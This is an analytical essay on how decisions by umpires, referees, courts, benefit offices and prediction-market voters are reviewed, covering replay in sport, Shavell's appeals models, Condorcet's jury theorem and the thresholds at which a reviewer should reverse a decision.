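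Collins does not think that officials always make the facts, though the word "ontological" suggests they do. A cricket ball either touched the bat or did not, and the umpire's job is to observe which. In football, whether a push in the penalty area deserves a penalty is a matter of degree, and the referee's judgement determines how the push is classified. Both officials have the authority to decide, but the umpire can have missed the touch.

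Because of television, officials were no longer the people best placed to judge, though they kept the authority to decide. According to the abstract of Collins's 2010 paper on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page, viewers and commentators could now make sound judgements too, and so had good reason to question officials. At the 2010 World Cup, a shot by England's Frank Lampard against Germany bounced well behind the goal line. Millions of people saw this on replays within seconds, but the referee had no replay and let play continue.

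Many people responded by asking for technology to locate the ball exactly. Collins thought this confused accuracy with justice. In *How should referees use technology in football?* (2010), a Cardiff University announcement, he proposed giving referees the same replays that viewers see, so they could avoid obvious mistakes. If the replays left real doubt about whether the ball had crossed the line, the referee could award the goal under a rule for such cases. The decision might still be wrong, but everyone could see that the referee had done his best.

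He later offered cricket as a sport that handles this well. In Cape Town in January 2020, an umpire gave the South African batsman Dean Elgar out caught, judging that the ball had brushed his bat, and Elgar challenged the decision. Television showed the pictures beside a sound trace, which had a tiny spike as the ball passed the bat, but Elgar's elbow might have caused the spike by hitting his pad. The television umpire had no clear grounds for reversing the decision, so it stood. Viewers had seen the same evidence, and few could have been sure of making a better decision.

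Collins also thinks precision is worth more in some rules than in others. A golf ball that topples in at the edge of the hole counts the same as one that drops into the middle, and no one minds. The offside rule exists because standing behind the defence gives an attacker an advantage, and a player who is a millimetre ahead gains almost none. He suspects this is why people dislike very fine offside rulings even when they assume the measurements are right.

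The proposal works when viewers can see better than the official, but they can be wrong in thinking so. Stauff describes the end of the 2021 Amstel Gold Race, a cycling event, where television replays seemed to show Tom Pidcock crossing the line first. The television camera was not quite in line with the finish, and its wide-angle lens distorted the picture. About ten minutes later, the jury read the official photo finish and gave the race to Wout van Aert. A jury that aimed only to satisfy viewers would have been tempted to name the wrong winner.

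Cycling's rules go further than most in defining the fact to be judged. The official finish line is wherever the photo-finish camera places it, and the paint on the road is only an approximation. A rider therefore cannot complain that the photograph disagrees with the paint, though he could still complain that the jury misread the photograph.

Bordner wants sports to use the most accurate method available and thinks this is also fairer. That seems right where the facts are definite and a good instrument exists. Collins's proposal of visible justice is more attractive where the instrument's error exceeds the margin in dispute, but it depends on other people being able to see a mistake. A disability claimant whose examiner misjudges her pain may be the only person who knows it, and a procedure that looks fair to everyone else does nothing to correct the mistake.

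### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

Prediction markets let people bet on events by buying shares that pay out if a stated answer proves correct. Somebody has to decide which answer is correct. In 2025, traders on one such market, Polymarket, argued over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit.

Zelensky had avoided suits since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. "Yes" shares would pay out if he was photographed or filmed in one between 22 May and 30 June 2025, and under the market's rules the answer was to be based on a consensus of credible reporting. In late June he went to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news organisations called the outfit a suit, and others avoided the word. The press reported more than $200 million in total trading on the question, but that figure counts a share again each time it changes hands, so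 less money depended on the answer.

Polymarket sent disputed questions to a separate system called UMA. Anyone could propose an answer by putting up a deposit, and the answer stood unless someone else put up a deposit to challenge it. If the challenges continued, holders of UMA's digital token voted. Each person's vote was weighted by the number of tokens they had committed, and votes stayed secret until voting closed. People who voted against the winning answer lost a small part of their tokens to those who had voted for it. In July the voters chose "No".

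This rule rewards agreement rather than truth. Suppose a voter is too small to change the outcome, thinks that "No" will win with probability q, gains g by siding with the winner and loses l otherwise. Voting "No" instead of "Yes" changes the expected payoff by

(2q − 1)(g + l)

This is positive whenever q is above one half, whatever the voter thinks of the jacket. Defenders of such a system argue that strangers can converge on the truth more easily than on any other answer, and that the token would lose its value if people stopped trusting the votes. This argument is plausible for a question such as who won an election. It is much weaker when the category is vague, because voters may then converge on whatever they expect a few large token holders to choose. The rules did not stop those holders from betting on the question themselves.

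The vote was final in that it decided who got paid. It did not change what Zelensky had worn, which the photographs showed and nobody disputed. Whether the outfit was a suit may have had no definite answer. But under the market's rules the result also depended on what credible news organisations had reported, which anyone could check. If most had called it a suit, "No" was wrong by the standard the voters were supposed to apply, but it was defensible if the reports were too divided to form a consensus.

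Traders who complained that the result was wrong were treating the written rule as the real one. They had a good argument, because a market only on how UMA would vote would have had no reason to mention suits or reporting. Another trader might answer that everyone knew how the system worked, so the shares were always a bet on the vote. If so, the market had become a game of scorer's discretion, and its prices were forecasts of what token holders would do.

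### Why the reviewing stops somewhere

If the voters can be wrong, someone could review the vote, and someone else could review that review. Jackson's imagined super-Supreme Court could err just as his own court could, so it would also need a court above it. If each level is added because the one below can err, no level is naturally the last.

Adding levels of appeal does not necessarily reduce errors. If each reviewer decides the case afresh, is wrong one time in ten, and replaces the previous answer, the final answer will be wrong one time in ten whether there are two reviewers or twenty, because only the last reviewer's decision stands. More levels reduce errors only if later reviewers know more, judge better, or use what earlier ones thought.

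Interpreting rules leads to a similar regress. In 1983, umpires applied a rule as written and took a home run away from George Brett of the Kansas City Royals because his bat had pine tar too far up the handle. The league's president, Lee MacPhail, reversed them on the ground that games should be won on the field and not on technicalities. Russell defends the reversal, arguing that officials should read rules in the light of fair play and sportsmanship. But Piacente points out that "sportsmanship" needs interpreting too. It could mean a contest without unfair advantages or the best possible performance, and these meanings lead to different judgments of home-run records set by players on drugs. A further principle for choosing between them would also need interpreting.

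Appeals end because people have to act on the result. A prison must either hold someone or let him go, and a league needs to know who plays in the next round. Further review also takes time and money that may be better spent elsewhere. These are good reasons to make a decision final, but they aren't evidence that it is right, since they would apply equally if it were wrong.

A final decision can still be wrong, so people can go on examining it. In football, for example, panels vote on which of the weekend's refereeing decisions were mistakes. The panels can be wrong too, and their votes don't change the match results.

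Courts sometimes say that their own final decisions were wrong. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed states to make gay sex a crime. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), it overruled *Bowers*, and the majority wrote that *Bowers* had been wrong when the Court decided it. Both decisions were final when the Court made them, and unless the Constitution left the question open, one of them was wrong.

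## How a second look corrects errors

A reviewer who decides every case afresh, with the same skill as the first judge, leaves as many errors as the first judge made. Suppose a court has decided 1,000 disputes, each between two people, and got 900 right and 100 wrong. A reviewer decides all 1,000 again, and her decisions replace the earlier ones. She is right 90% of the time, whether or not the first decision was right.

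The reviewer corrects 90 of the 100 wrong decisions. But she errs in one case out of ten, so she also reverses 90 of the 900 right decisions. Together with the 10 errors she missed, that makes 100 wrong decisions. The court has paid for 1,000 reviews and has as many errors as before, though most of them now affect different people.

Now let the losers choose what she reviews. They appeal 80 of the 100 wrong decisions and 90 of the 900 right ones. She corrects 72 of the wrong decisions (80 × 0.9) and wrongly reverses 9 of the right ones (90 × 0.1):

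100 − 72 + 9 = 37

Of the 37 errors that remain, 20 are decisions nobody appealed, 8 are wrong decisions she upheld, and 9 are new errors made on review. The court needed only 170 reviews to achieve this result.

The reviewer is no better than before, but she sees a different mix of cases. Wrong decisions make up 10% of all the court's decisions and 47% of those the losers appealed. If a share w of the decisions under review is wrong, and the reviewer is right with probability k, she corrects more errors than she makes when

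wk > (1 − w)(1 − k)

which simplifies to w > 1 − k. Review reduces errors only if the share of wrong decisions among the cases reviewed is larger than the reviewer's own error rate. A random sample of 170 cases would contain about 17 wrong decisions, and she would correct and create about 15 errors each.

Good selection can make up for a poor reviewer. A reviewer who is right only 60% of the time, far worse than the first judge, would correct 48 of the same 80 errors and add 36, leaving 88. In *Appeals Mechanisms, Litigant Selection, and the Structure of Judicial Hierarchies*, Cameron and Kornhauser (2006) use the same factors, how often people appeal wrong decisions and how often appeals correct or introduce errors, to work out when another level of courts would be desirable.

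The example may overstate how many errors review corrects, because it assumes the reviewer is as accurate on appealed cases as on all the others (90%). People may be more likely to appeal hard cases, and in one of Cameron and Kornhauser's models they appeal only those. If the reviewer were right in only 75% of the appealed cases, about 62 errors would remain instead of 37.

### Shavell's model

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1995), offers an explanation for why losers would appeal 80% of the wrong decisions and only 10% of the right ones. He argued that people who lose a case often know whether the court got it wrong, and that a right of appeal lets society use what they know. He later restated the model with worked figures in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003).

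In the basic model, a losing litigant can tell whether the trial court made a mistake. The appeals court can't be certain, but it is more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one. It follows its usual rules and infers nothing from the fact that someone appealed. An appeal costs the litigant money, and the state can add a fee or pay a subsidy. The state can also spend more to improve accuracy at trial, on appeal, or both. It aims to minimise the sum of trial costs, appeal costs and the harm from errors that remain.

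Suppose a litigant would gain $100,000 from a reversal, and the appeals court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 30% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $80,000 on average to a litigant who should have won and $30,000 to one who deserved to lose. If appealing costs $50,000, only the litigants who should have won will do it. In general, the litigants sort themselves in this way when

rg < a + b < qg

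where g is the gain from a reversal, q and r are the chances of reversing a wrong and a right decision, a is the litigant's own cost of appealing, and b is the fee (or, if negative, the subsidy).

If appealing cost only $10,000, everyone who lost would appeal, and the state could deter all but the wronged litigants with a $40,000 fee. If it cost $100,000, nobody would appeal, and a $50,000 subsidy would lead only the wronged litigants to do so. Since q is larger than r, some fee or subsidy can always separate the two groups. The state does not need to know which litigants have a good case, because it charges or pays them all the same amount and lets them decide whether to appeal.

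A single fee works less well when litigants have different amounts at stake. Suppose the chances of reversal are the same as before and an appeal costs $50,000 in total. A wronged litigant with $50,000 at stake would not appeal, because an 80% chance of reversal would be worth only $40,000 to him. A litigant with $200,000 at stake would appeal even a correct decision, because a 30% chance of reversal would be worth $60,000. If the total cost were half the stake, the first litigant would appeal and the second would not. But the state would have to know the stake, which is difficult if a litigant cares about his reputation as well as the money.

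### Appeals or better trials

Sorting the litigants does not by itself justify having appeals. An appeal also uses up the time of judges, lawyers and the other party, and it sometimes fails to correct the error. Shavell compares these costs with the harm of leaving the error alone. In his example, an uncorrected error does $500,000 of harm, an appeal costs society $150,000, and the appeals court reverses 80% of errors. With appeals, each trial error costs society

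$150,000 + 0.2 × $500,000 = $250,000

which is half of what it would cost without them. At these figures, appeals are worth having whenever an error does more than $187,500 of harm ($150,000 ÷ 0.8). Below that, it is cheaper to live with the mistake.

The case for spending on appeals rather than on better trials is that the money goes only to the cases litigants bring back, instead of being spread across every case. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, if sorting is perfect, the losers appeal all 100 wrong decisions and no others. The appeals cost $15 million and correct 80 errors. The same money would add $15,000 to the budget of each trial, and it would have to cut the trial error rate from 10% to 2% to do as well.

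Some improvements to trials would still be worth paying for. A measure that cost $1,000 per trial and prevented half the errors would cost $1 million and save $12.5 million, since each error prevented saves $250,000. Without appeals it would save twice as much. This is why Shavell concludes that society should spend less on the accuracy of trials when it has an appeals court than when it does not. (Whether judges themselves take less care when someone can correct them is a separate question.)

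A further level of appeal is likewise worth adding if its cost, plus the expected harm from errors it fails to reverse, is less than the harm errors would cause without it. Under certain conditions, accuracy should also rise with each level, because fewer chances to correct an error remain.

Shavell's argument also explains why losing parties should start appeals, rather than higher courts picking cases themselves. A higher court can easily see that two lower courts have read a statute differently, or that the law has a gap, and could deal with either on its own initiative. But losing parties can often tell when an ordinary decision is wrong, which is hard for a higher court to see among a thousand others.

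Shavell (2010) later considered litigants who differ in their chance of success on appeal. If a reversal is very unlikely, an appeal costs more than it is worth. If a reversal is likely enough, the court should hear the appeal in full. For cases in between, he recommends discretionary review, in which the higher court first decides whether to take the case and avoids the cost of a full appeal when it declines.

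### What a judge can infer from an appeal

If only wronged litigants appeal, a judge who understands this can infer from the appeal alone that the trial court made a mistake, and reverse without reading the file. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, argued that this destroys the sorting. Once judges reverse every decision they review, litigants who deserved to lose will appeal too. An appeal is then worth the full $100,000 to both groups, so no fee can separate them, and judges can no longer infer a mistake from an appeal.

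Schwartz could think of only one other way to separate good appeals from bad ones. Lawyers might charge more for a bad appeal because building an argument for it takes more work. But he expected contingency fees, under which the lawyer takes a share of any winnings, to remove most of that difference.

Shavell had seen the problem, and his original article proposed that procedural rules tell judges to disregard the fact of an appeal. Schwartz replied that this solution is not "subgame perfect", which in game theory means that someone would have reason to abandon the plan when the time came to carry it out. Under Shavell's rule, a judge who wants to reach the right result and has good reason to think the appellant was in the right would have to rule against her own belief.

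Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, kept the assumption that judges base their decisions on what happened at trial. Teachers of civil procedure had told him that other lawyers would think it unseemly for an appeals judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason for her decision, and that doing so might even be grounds for reversing her. In the 2003 restatement, he added that appeals courts guard against drawing inferences from the fact of an appeal by considering only evidence in the trial record.

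This reply is only partly convincing, since a judge can act on a reason she would never write down. But judges do not reverse everything. Daughety and Reinganum (2000), in *Appealing judgments*, cite a figure from the judge and scholar Richard Posner that appeals courts upheld the lower court in about 90% of civil appeals from 1992 on. That counts against the collapse Schwartz described, but it also fits poorly with Shavell's basic model. If every appellant had been wronged, the courts would have missed about nine errors in ten. More likely, many people appeal correct decisions, and appeals courts leave some errors alone because they defer to trial courts on the facts.

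Schwartz also objected that Shavell let losers choose whether to appeal but took the number of trials as fixed. If more accurate trials discouraged hopeless lawsuits, there would be fewer trials to pay for, and better trials would look cheaper compared with appeals. Shavell answered in part that even if only people with good cases sued and they always won, trial judges could still set the wrong damages or punishment.

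Later models let judges draw the inference and found that some sorting can survive. Cameron and Kornhauser (2005), in *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy*, summarise one in which both litigants know after the trial who should have won. The appeals court discovers the truth with probability π and otherwise learns nothing. When it learns nothing it reverses, because it expects only wronged litigants to appeal. Someone who deserved to lose can therefore win only if the court learns nothing, and he will stay away if

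(1 − π)d < c

where d is the amount at stake and c is the cost of appealing. With $100,000 at stake and a cost of $50,000, the court has to find the truth more than half the time. If appealing costs only $10,000, it has to do so more than 90% of the time. If it falls short, some litigants who deserved to lose will appeal as well, and the court will reverse only some of the cases in which it learned nothing.

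The court in this model never comes across misleading evidence, which makes the threat of discovery stronger than it would be with a fallible reviewer. Still, the model is a partial answer to Schwartz's objection, because a judge can give some weight to the fact of an appeal without encouraging everyone to appeal, as long as she is also likely to catch those who shouldn't have appealed.

Daughety and Reinganum reach a related result for disputes about how broadly to interpret a law. In their model, the losing defendant and the appeals court each have a private indication of how a higher court would rule. The defendant appeals only if his indication is favourable enough, so the appeals court treats the appeal as weak evidence in his favour. The evidence is stronger when appealing is expensive, because defendants with poor cases then don't appeal.

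If the appeals court has no information of its own, however, its ruling cannot depend on whether a particular defendant's case is good. Either all the defendants then appeal or none do, so the court learns nothing from an appeal. The losers' knowledge therefore helps a reviewer only if she can check a case herself.

### More time, new evidence and more judges

Review can also reduce errors because the reviewer has advantages that the first judge lacked. She may have more time, evidence that arrived later, or colleagues who decide the case with her. Each of these helps more when it frees her from the causes of the first judge's errors.

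More time helps if the first judge was in a hurry. An examiner with twenty minutes may miss a test result on page 60 that a reviewer with a whole day would find. But a day's reading will not reveal that the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples. Suppose half of the wrong decisions in the 1,000-decision example rest on documents that mislead the reviewer too. Of the 80 wrong decisions appealed to her, she can then correct only 36, which is 90% of the 40 with reliable documents. If she still makes 9 wrongful reversals, 73 errors remain instead of 37.

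New evidence, such as a second laboratory's repeat of the test, can remove a shared cause of error, but many appeals do not allow it. Daughety and Reinganum write that US trial courts spend their time and money establishing the facts, while appeals courts generally accept those facts and concentrate on the law, with law clerks to help them research it. An appeals court is therefore well placed to correct a misreading of a statute, but if the trial court believed a lying witness, the appeals judges usually start from the same false account.

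Adding judges can help a great deal. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each judge is more likely than not to be right, and they err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If each reviewer instead replaced the previous answer, the final answer would be right only 90% of the time.

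If the three judges share every error, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as each judge alone. Most panels presumably fall somewhere between this and full independence. Suppose that in half of all cases the judges rely on the same source and give the same answer, which is right 90% of the time, and that in the other half they err independently. The majority is then right 93.6% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.972). Even a thousand judges could not do better than 95%, because they would still be wrong in a tenth of the cases where they relied on the same source.

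The table applies these figures to the 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. In every row, each reviewer is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the first judge.

| Who reviews, and what | Reviewers' judgements | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer, all decisions | 1,000 | 100 |
| One reviewer, the 170 appeals | 170 | 37 |
| Three independent reviewers, all decisions | 3,000 | 28 |
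| Three independent reviewers, the 170 appeals | 510 | 25 |
| Three reviewers who share every error, the 170 appeals | 510 | 37 |

Three independent reviewers leave slightly fewer errors when they hear only the appeals than when they review every case. If they also reviewed the 830 decisions that nobody appealed, they would correct most of the 20 errors among them but wrongly reverse about 23 correct decisions. Three independent reviewers on every case still leave fewer errors than one reviewer who hears only the appeals (28 against 37), but they need 3,000 judgements instead of 170.

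Judges can also lose their independence by following one another. In another model by Daughety and Reinganum, several courts of equal rank face the same legal question in turn. Each new court does less of its own research and relies more on what earlier courts decided. If the first few courts were wrong, the rest may follow them indefinitely, because a court can't reconsider until someone brings a case. Ten courts that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than the first two or three.

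### Wrong decisions that nobody appeals

All the gains from selection depend on wronged people appealing. If losers appealed only 20 of the 100 wrong decisions, and still appealed 90 of the right ones, the single reviewer would correct 18 errors and make 9, leaving 91 wrong decisions. If they appealed only 10 of the wrong decisions, she would make as many errors as she corrected, and with fewer she would add errors overall.

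Some wrong decisions leave nobody with a reason to appeal. The court in the example settled disputes between two people, so every mistake hurt somebody who could complain. But when a benefit office wrongly pays a claimant, the only person who knows may be the one receiving the money. Appeals can then correct wrong refusals but not wrong payments, which is one reason for a body such as the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council to review some decisions that nobody has appealed.

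In other cases the wronged person does not know they were wronged. A patient may not know that a surgeon was careless, so she cannot tell whether a court was right to reject her claim. Cameron and Kornhauser studied this problem by assuming that the defendant always knows whether he is liable but the plaintiff may not. When the evidence is inconclusive, their best rule is for the lower court to decide against the defendant, even if it thinks he is probably not liable. If the decision is wrong, he will know and appeal, whereas an uninformed plaintiff might let a wrong decision stand.

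By the same logic, a benefit office should refuse a claimant whenever it is unsure how bad her pain is, because she knows and can appeal. That rule works only if the informed party will appeal, and it would be harsh on a claimant who was too ill, too poor or too discouraged to do so. In the model, the decision to appeal depends only on the expected gain and the cost, but a real claimant may be unable to wait two years for an answer, however good her case.

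Even professionals with good reason to appeal leave many errors unchallenged. According to UmpScorecards, baseball umpires get roughly 6% of pitches wrong, but players challenged only 2.6% in the league's 2025 trial. If umpires erred at a similar rate in the trial, more than half of their wrong calls would have stood even if every challenge had been justified. The players had a limited number of challenges and two seconds to decide, and many of the wrong calls probably mattered little.

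Property tax offers evidence about who appeals when more is at stake. US local governments tax homes on their assessed value, and owners who think their assessment is too high can appeal. In *The Assessment Gap*, Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard (2022) compared assessments with market prices across the country and found that Black and Hispanic residents bore a tax burden 10–13% higher than white residents did for the same public services. If the most over-assessed owners were the most likely to appeal, appeals should have narrowed this gap.

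Appeal records from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, showed the opposite. Minority homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically got a smaller reduction when they won. The records cannot show whether a particular owner knew that her assessment was too high. But the same paperwork is more likely to put off an owner who has a lower chance of winning and less to gain, even if her assessment is just as wrong as her neighbour's.

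## How sure a reviewer must be before reversing

The reviewer who reheard the 1,000 court decisions reversed whenever she disagreed with the first judge. Many institutions forbid reversing on disagreement alone. For years, a call in American professional football stood unless the replay gave "indisputable visual evidence" of an error, even if the referee watching it thought the call was probably wrong. US appeals courts regularly uphold findings of fact that their own judges would not have made.

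Rules like these are standards of review, which set how sure the reviewer must be of an error before reversing. A triggering standard applies earlier and sets how much evidence of error is needed to start a review. An institution can set one high and the other low. A baseball player can have a pitch reviewed just by tapping his helmet, and the camera-based review gives the umpire's call no weight. A manager who challenges a call at first base doesn't need proof either, but the video officials will overturn the umpire only on clear and convincing evidence. The US Supreme Court turns away most cases but decides the legal questions afresh in those it takes.

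Starting a review should usually require less evidence than reversing a decision, because starting one commits nobody to a result. Suppose a doctor writes to a benefit office that a claimant's file contains another patient's test results. The letter is a strong reason to check the file, but the doctor may be mistaken, so the office shouldn't pay the claimant on the letter alone.

A demanding standard for triggering a review is hardest on people who cannot see how the decision was reached. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They point out that the person affected has to find the error. If an office requires proof of a mistake before it will review a decision, but withholds the relevant records, few requests will succeed however many mistakes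 it makes.

### From deciding afresh to clear error

In US courts, the standard of review depends mostly on the kind of question. An appeals court decides questions of law, such as what a statute means, afresh (*de novo*). When a trial judge has found the facts without a jury, the appeals court may set aside a finding only if it is "clearly erroneous". It reverses many decisions about running a trial, such as whether to grant a postponement, only for abuse of discretion. A federal court reviewing a Social Security disability decision asks whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept them.

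The usual definition of clear error comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gypsum Co* (1948). A finding is clearly erroneous when there is some evidence for it but the reviewing court, having considered all the evidence, has a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". The government had accused makers of gypsum board of conspiring to fix prices, and the trial court found the conspiracy unproven. The Supreme Court reversed. Documents from the time contradicted the makers' denials, and an appeals judge can read a document as well as a trial judge can.

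The following year, in another antitrust case where the evidence would have supported a conclusion either way, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trial court's choice between two permissible views of the evidence is not clear error. It applied the same rule in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). The trial judge had found that a city passed over a woman for the job of recreation director because of her sex. An appeals court read the record differently and reversed, and the Supreme Court restored the finding. In *Martino v. Popoff* (2021), the Ninth Circuit quoted the rule that an appeals court may not reverse a plausible finding even if it is convinced that it would have weighed the evidence differently.

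The familiar reason for this deference is that the trial judge watched the witnesses. The Second Circuit's *Hanson Trust PLC v. ML SCM Acquisition, Inc* (1986) gives this reason for cases that depend on whom to believe, because a transcript doesn't record a witness's demeanour. But *Anderson* extends the deference to findings based on documents, so the Court needed other reasons too. It said trial judges become good at finding facts because they do it all the time, and that repeating their work on appeal would use a lot of court resources and add little accuracy.

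An appeals court has less reason to defer to the trial judge on questions of law than on questions of fact. The trial judge is no better placed than anyone else to interpret a statute, and appeals judges sit in panels with more time to study it. Wrongly believing a witness harms the parties to that case, but if an appeals court leaves a misread statute uncorrected, other judges may repeat the error for years.

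Recordings weaken the argument from demeanour, but lawyers disagree about whether appeals courts should therefore defer less to trial courts. Sabatino (2024), a New Jersey appeals judge, writes that the usual deference may be inappropriate when a recording clearly contradicts the trial court's findings on an important point. He also warns that footage can be blurry, incomplete or skewed, and that viewers may see what they expect to see. Magnuson and Thumma argue in *Why Audio-Video Recordings in and of Trial Court Proceedings Should Not Change* that appeals courts should defer as much as they did before. Their example is a trial in which the only eyewitness testified by video and a security camera filmed someone of the defendant's height and build, but not his face.

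An appeals judge can watch both recordings as well as the trial court could, but she can't identify the person from either one. She learns more from the recordings than she would from a transcript, so she may become convinced of an error more often, even if the standard for how convinced she must be stays the same.

### Working out the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the first decision is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows. Correcting an error gains V, and a wrongful reversal loses V. Any reversal also costs D in disruption, the trouble of undoing something people have already acted on. Reversing is better than leaving the decision alone if

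pV − (1 − p)V − D > 0

which simplifies to

p > 1/2 + D/(2V)

If reversing causes no disruption (D = 0), the reviewer should reverse whenever the decision is more likely wrong than right. If D is 0.4V, she should reverse only when she is more than 70% sure the decision is wrong (0.5 + 0.4/2). Once D reaches V, she should never reverse, because the disruption would do at least as much harm as even a certain correction would do good.

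To see how a higher bar affects errors, suppose a reviewer has 100 decisions. She thinks 40 of them are 90% likely to be wrong, 30 are 60% likely and 30 are 20% likely, and her estimates are sound. On average, 60 of the decisions are therefore wrong before she starts. In the table, each remaining error counts as a loss of V, and each reversal adds a loss of D.

| She reverses if *p* is above | Reversals | Errors left | Total cost if D = 0 | Total cost if D = 0.4V |
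|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 22 | 22V | 50V |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 28V | 44V |
| 95% | 0 | 60 | 60V | 60V |

The 70% bar leaves six more errors than the 50% bar but avoids 30 reversals, so it is better if each reversal causes a loss of 0.4V and worse if reversal causes none. The 95% bar is the worst of the three in both columns because it prevents her from reversing even the 40 decisions that are almost certainly wrong.

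The formula also helps explain why courts defer less on law than on fact. If a misread statute will affect later cases, V is large compared with the disruption in the case at hand, so the threshold falls towards one half.

It assumes that a wrongful reversal does exactly as much harm as a correction does good. If it loses a different amount, L, the threshold becomes

p > (L + D)/(V + L)

A single bar for every reversal makes sense only where overturning a correct decision is about as bad as upholding a wrong one. In criminal cases, the two can be far from equal. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is therefore ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, and we ignore disruption, a reviewer should overturn a conviction if there is more than a 9% chance (1/11) that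 it is wrong, but an acquittal only if that chance is more than 91% (10/11). Courts do not use numbers like these, and American prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal at all.

### Counting the first judge's view twice

The probability that the first decision was wrong, *p*, already accounts for how well placed the first judge was. If an official was closer to the play, or a trial judge saw the witness, his decision is good evidence and *p* is lower. People often cite these advantages to defend a high bar for reversal, but raising the bar because of them would count them twice.

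Suppose umpires get 90% of a certain kind of call right, so the odds that a given call is wrong are 1 to 9. A reviewer then sees something on the replay that is four times as likely to appear if the call was wrong as if it was right. If the umpire and the camera do not share a cause of error, she should multiply the odds by four, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of error of about 31%. She should let the call stand even if reversal requires only a 50% probability of error. If she ignored the umpire and started from even odds, she would be 80% sure of an error. She needs no special rule about respecting umpires, because their accuracy is already included in the starting odds.

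The objection doesn't apply to the term D/(2V), because the disruption from a reversal doesn't depend on who saw the play better. Reversing a decision would be just as disruptive if the first judge had tossed a coin. So a league can justify setting the bar above one half by showing that reversals are disruptive, but the official's good view alone doesn't justify it.

In practice, reviewers may not combine the umpire's call with the video as the formula requires, and may judge from the video alone. If the umpire is right 90% of the time, such a reviewer would have to be more than 90% sure from the video alone that the call was wrong before it was more likely wrong than right overall. Telling her to reverse only when the video is very clear could then be a rough way to give the umpire's call its proper weight.

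But how much weight a reviewer should give the umpire's call depends on which calls reach her, and she sees the ones people doubted. If half of all challenged calls are wrong, the umpire's call is no evidence about a challenged play. The threshold for a reviewer who judges by the video alone should then return to 50%, plus whatever margin the disruption of reversing justifies.

### The argument over instant replay

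The law professor Joseph Blocher asked why football officials do not review replays afresh, as appeals courts review questions of law. The New Republic's *Football, Instant Replay, and Arbitrariness* reported the discussion that followed among legal bloggers. According to Slate, many of them began from the principle that someone deciding facts usually makes the fewest errors by choosing the answer that seems more likely to be right, as juries do in ordinary civil cases.

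In "Replay" (*California Law Review*, 2011), Mitchell Berman asks what standard of review a sport should use for replays. He describes the conventional view as entrenching the call on the field, so that a reviewer should let it stand unless certain it was wrong. Blackman (2011) reprints the article's abstract in *The Jurisprudence of Sports and Standards of Appellate Review for Instant Replay*.

Besides disruption, reviewers' overconfidence is a reason to make calls hard to reverse. A camera angle can make a player's foot look inbounds when it is not, and a reviewer who has just watched it in slow motion six times may feel surer than she should. If the calls that reviewers feel 90% sure are wrong turn out to be wrong only 70% of the time, a league that wants a 70% bar should tell reviewers to reverse only when they feel 90% sure. A team that wrongly loses a touchdown loses the same points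 whether the reviewer caused the error or left it alone, but a league may think a wrongful reversal is worse because it is more embarrassing to get a call wrong after taking time to watch the video.

A bar as high as "indisputable" is hard to justify on any of these grounds. One can run the formula backwards to find how costly disruption would have to be:

D/V = 2t − 1

where *t* is the threshold. If "indisputable" means 95% sure, disruption must cost nine-tenths as much as the wrong call itself. That is hard to believe of a football play, since the game has already stopped for the review.

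Dorf on Law's *The Evidentiary Threshold for Instant Replay Reversal is Too High* (2015), written after officials let a disputed out-of-bounds call stand against the Wisconsin basketball team, notes that the standard for reversing a call on replay appears, on its face, to exceed proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The criminal standard protects defendants from wrongful conviction, which is a worse mistake than wrongful acquittal, whereas the replay standard protects whichever team the original call happened to favour.

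A high bar for reversal preserves the noise in first decisions. Suppose two officials see identical passes, and video shows that each was probably, but not indisputably, caught. One official calls a catch and the other calls an incomplete pass. Under a high bar both calls stand, and the results differ only because of what each official thought he saw. A reviewer who chose the more likely answer would usually rule both passes catches.

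*Instant Replay in the NFL* (2009) finds replay a fairly good analogy for appeals in court. It quotes advice that lawyers should use football's standard for reversing calls to explain that not all mistakes can be corrected.

### Overturned, confirmed and left to stand

Baseball's video review results show how often the standard for overturning a call matters. These reviews cover calls such as whether a runner was safe, but not balls and strikes, which have a separate camera system. In the 2026 season, teams made 1,294 challenges, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Officials overturned 52.9% of the calls, confirmed 18.8% and let the other 28.4% stand because they lacked clear and convincing evidence to overturn them. Reviews took 1 minute 25 seconds on average.

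The umpire's call counts whether officials rule that it is "confirmed" or that it "stands." When they confirm a call that a runner was out, they claim that the video shows he was out. When they let the call stand, they claim only that the video does not clearly show he was safe. They may think he was probably out or probably safe, or they may have no idea because another player blocked every camera.

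The 367 calls that stood therefore make it uncertain how often umpires were wrong on challenged calls. Suppose officials were right about every call they overturned or confirmed. If all the calls left standing were correct, umpires were wrong on 684 of the challenged calls, or 53%. If all of them were wrong, the total is 1,051, or 81%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. Treating every unreversed call as correct means choosing the lowest possible figure without any evidence for it.

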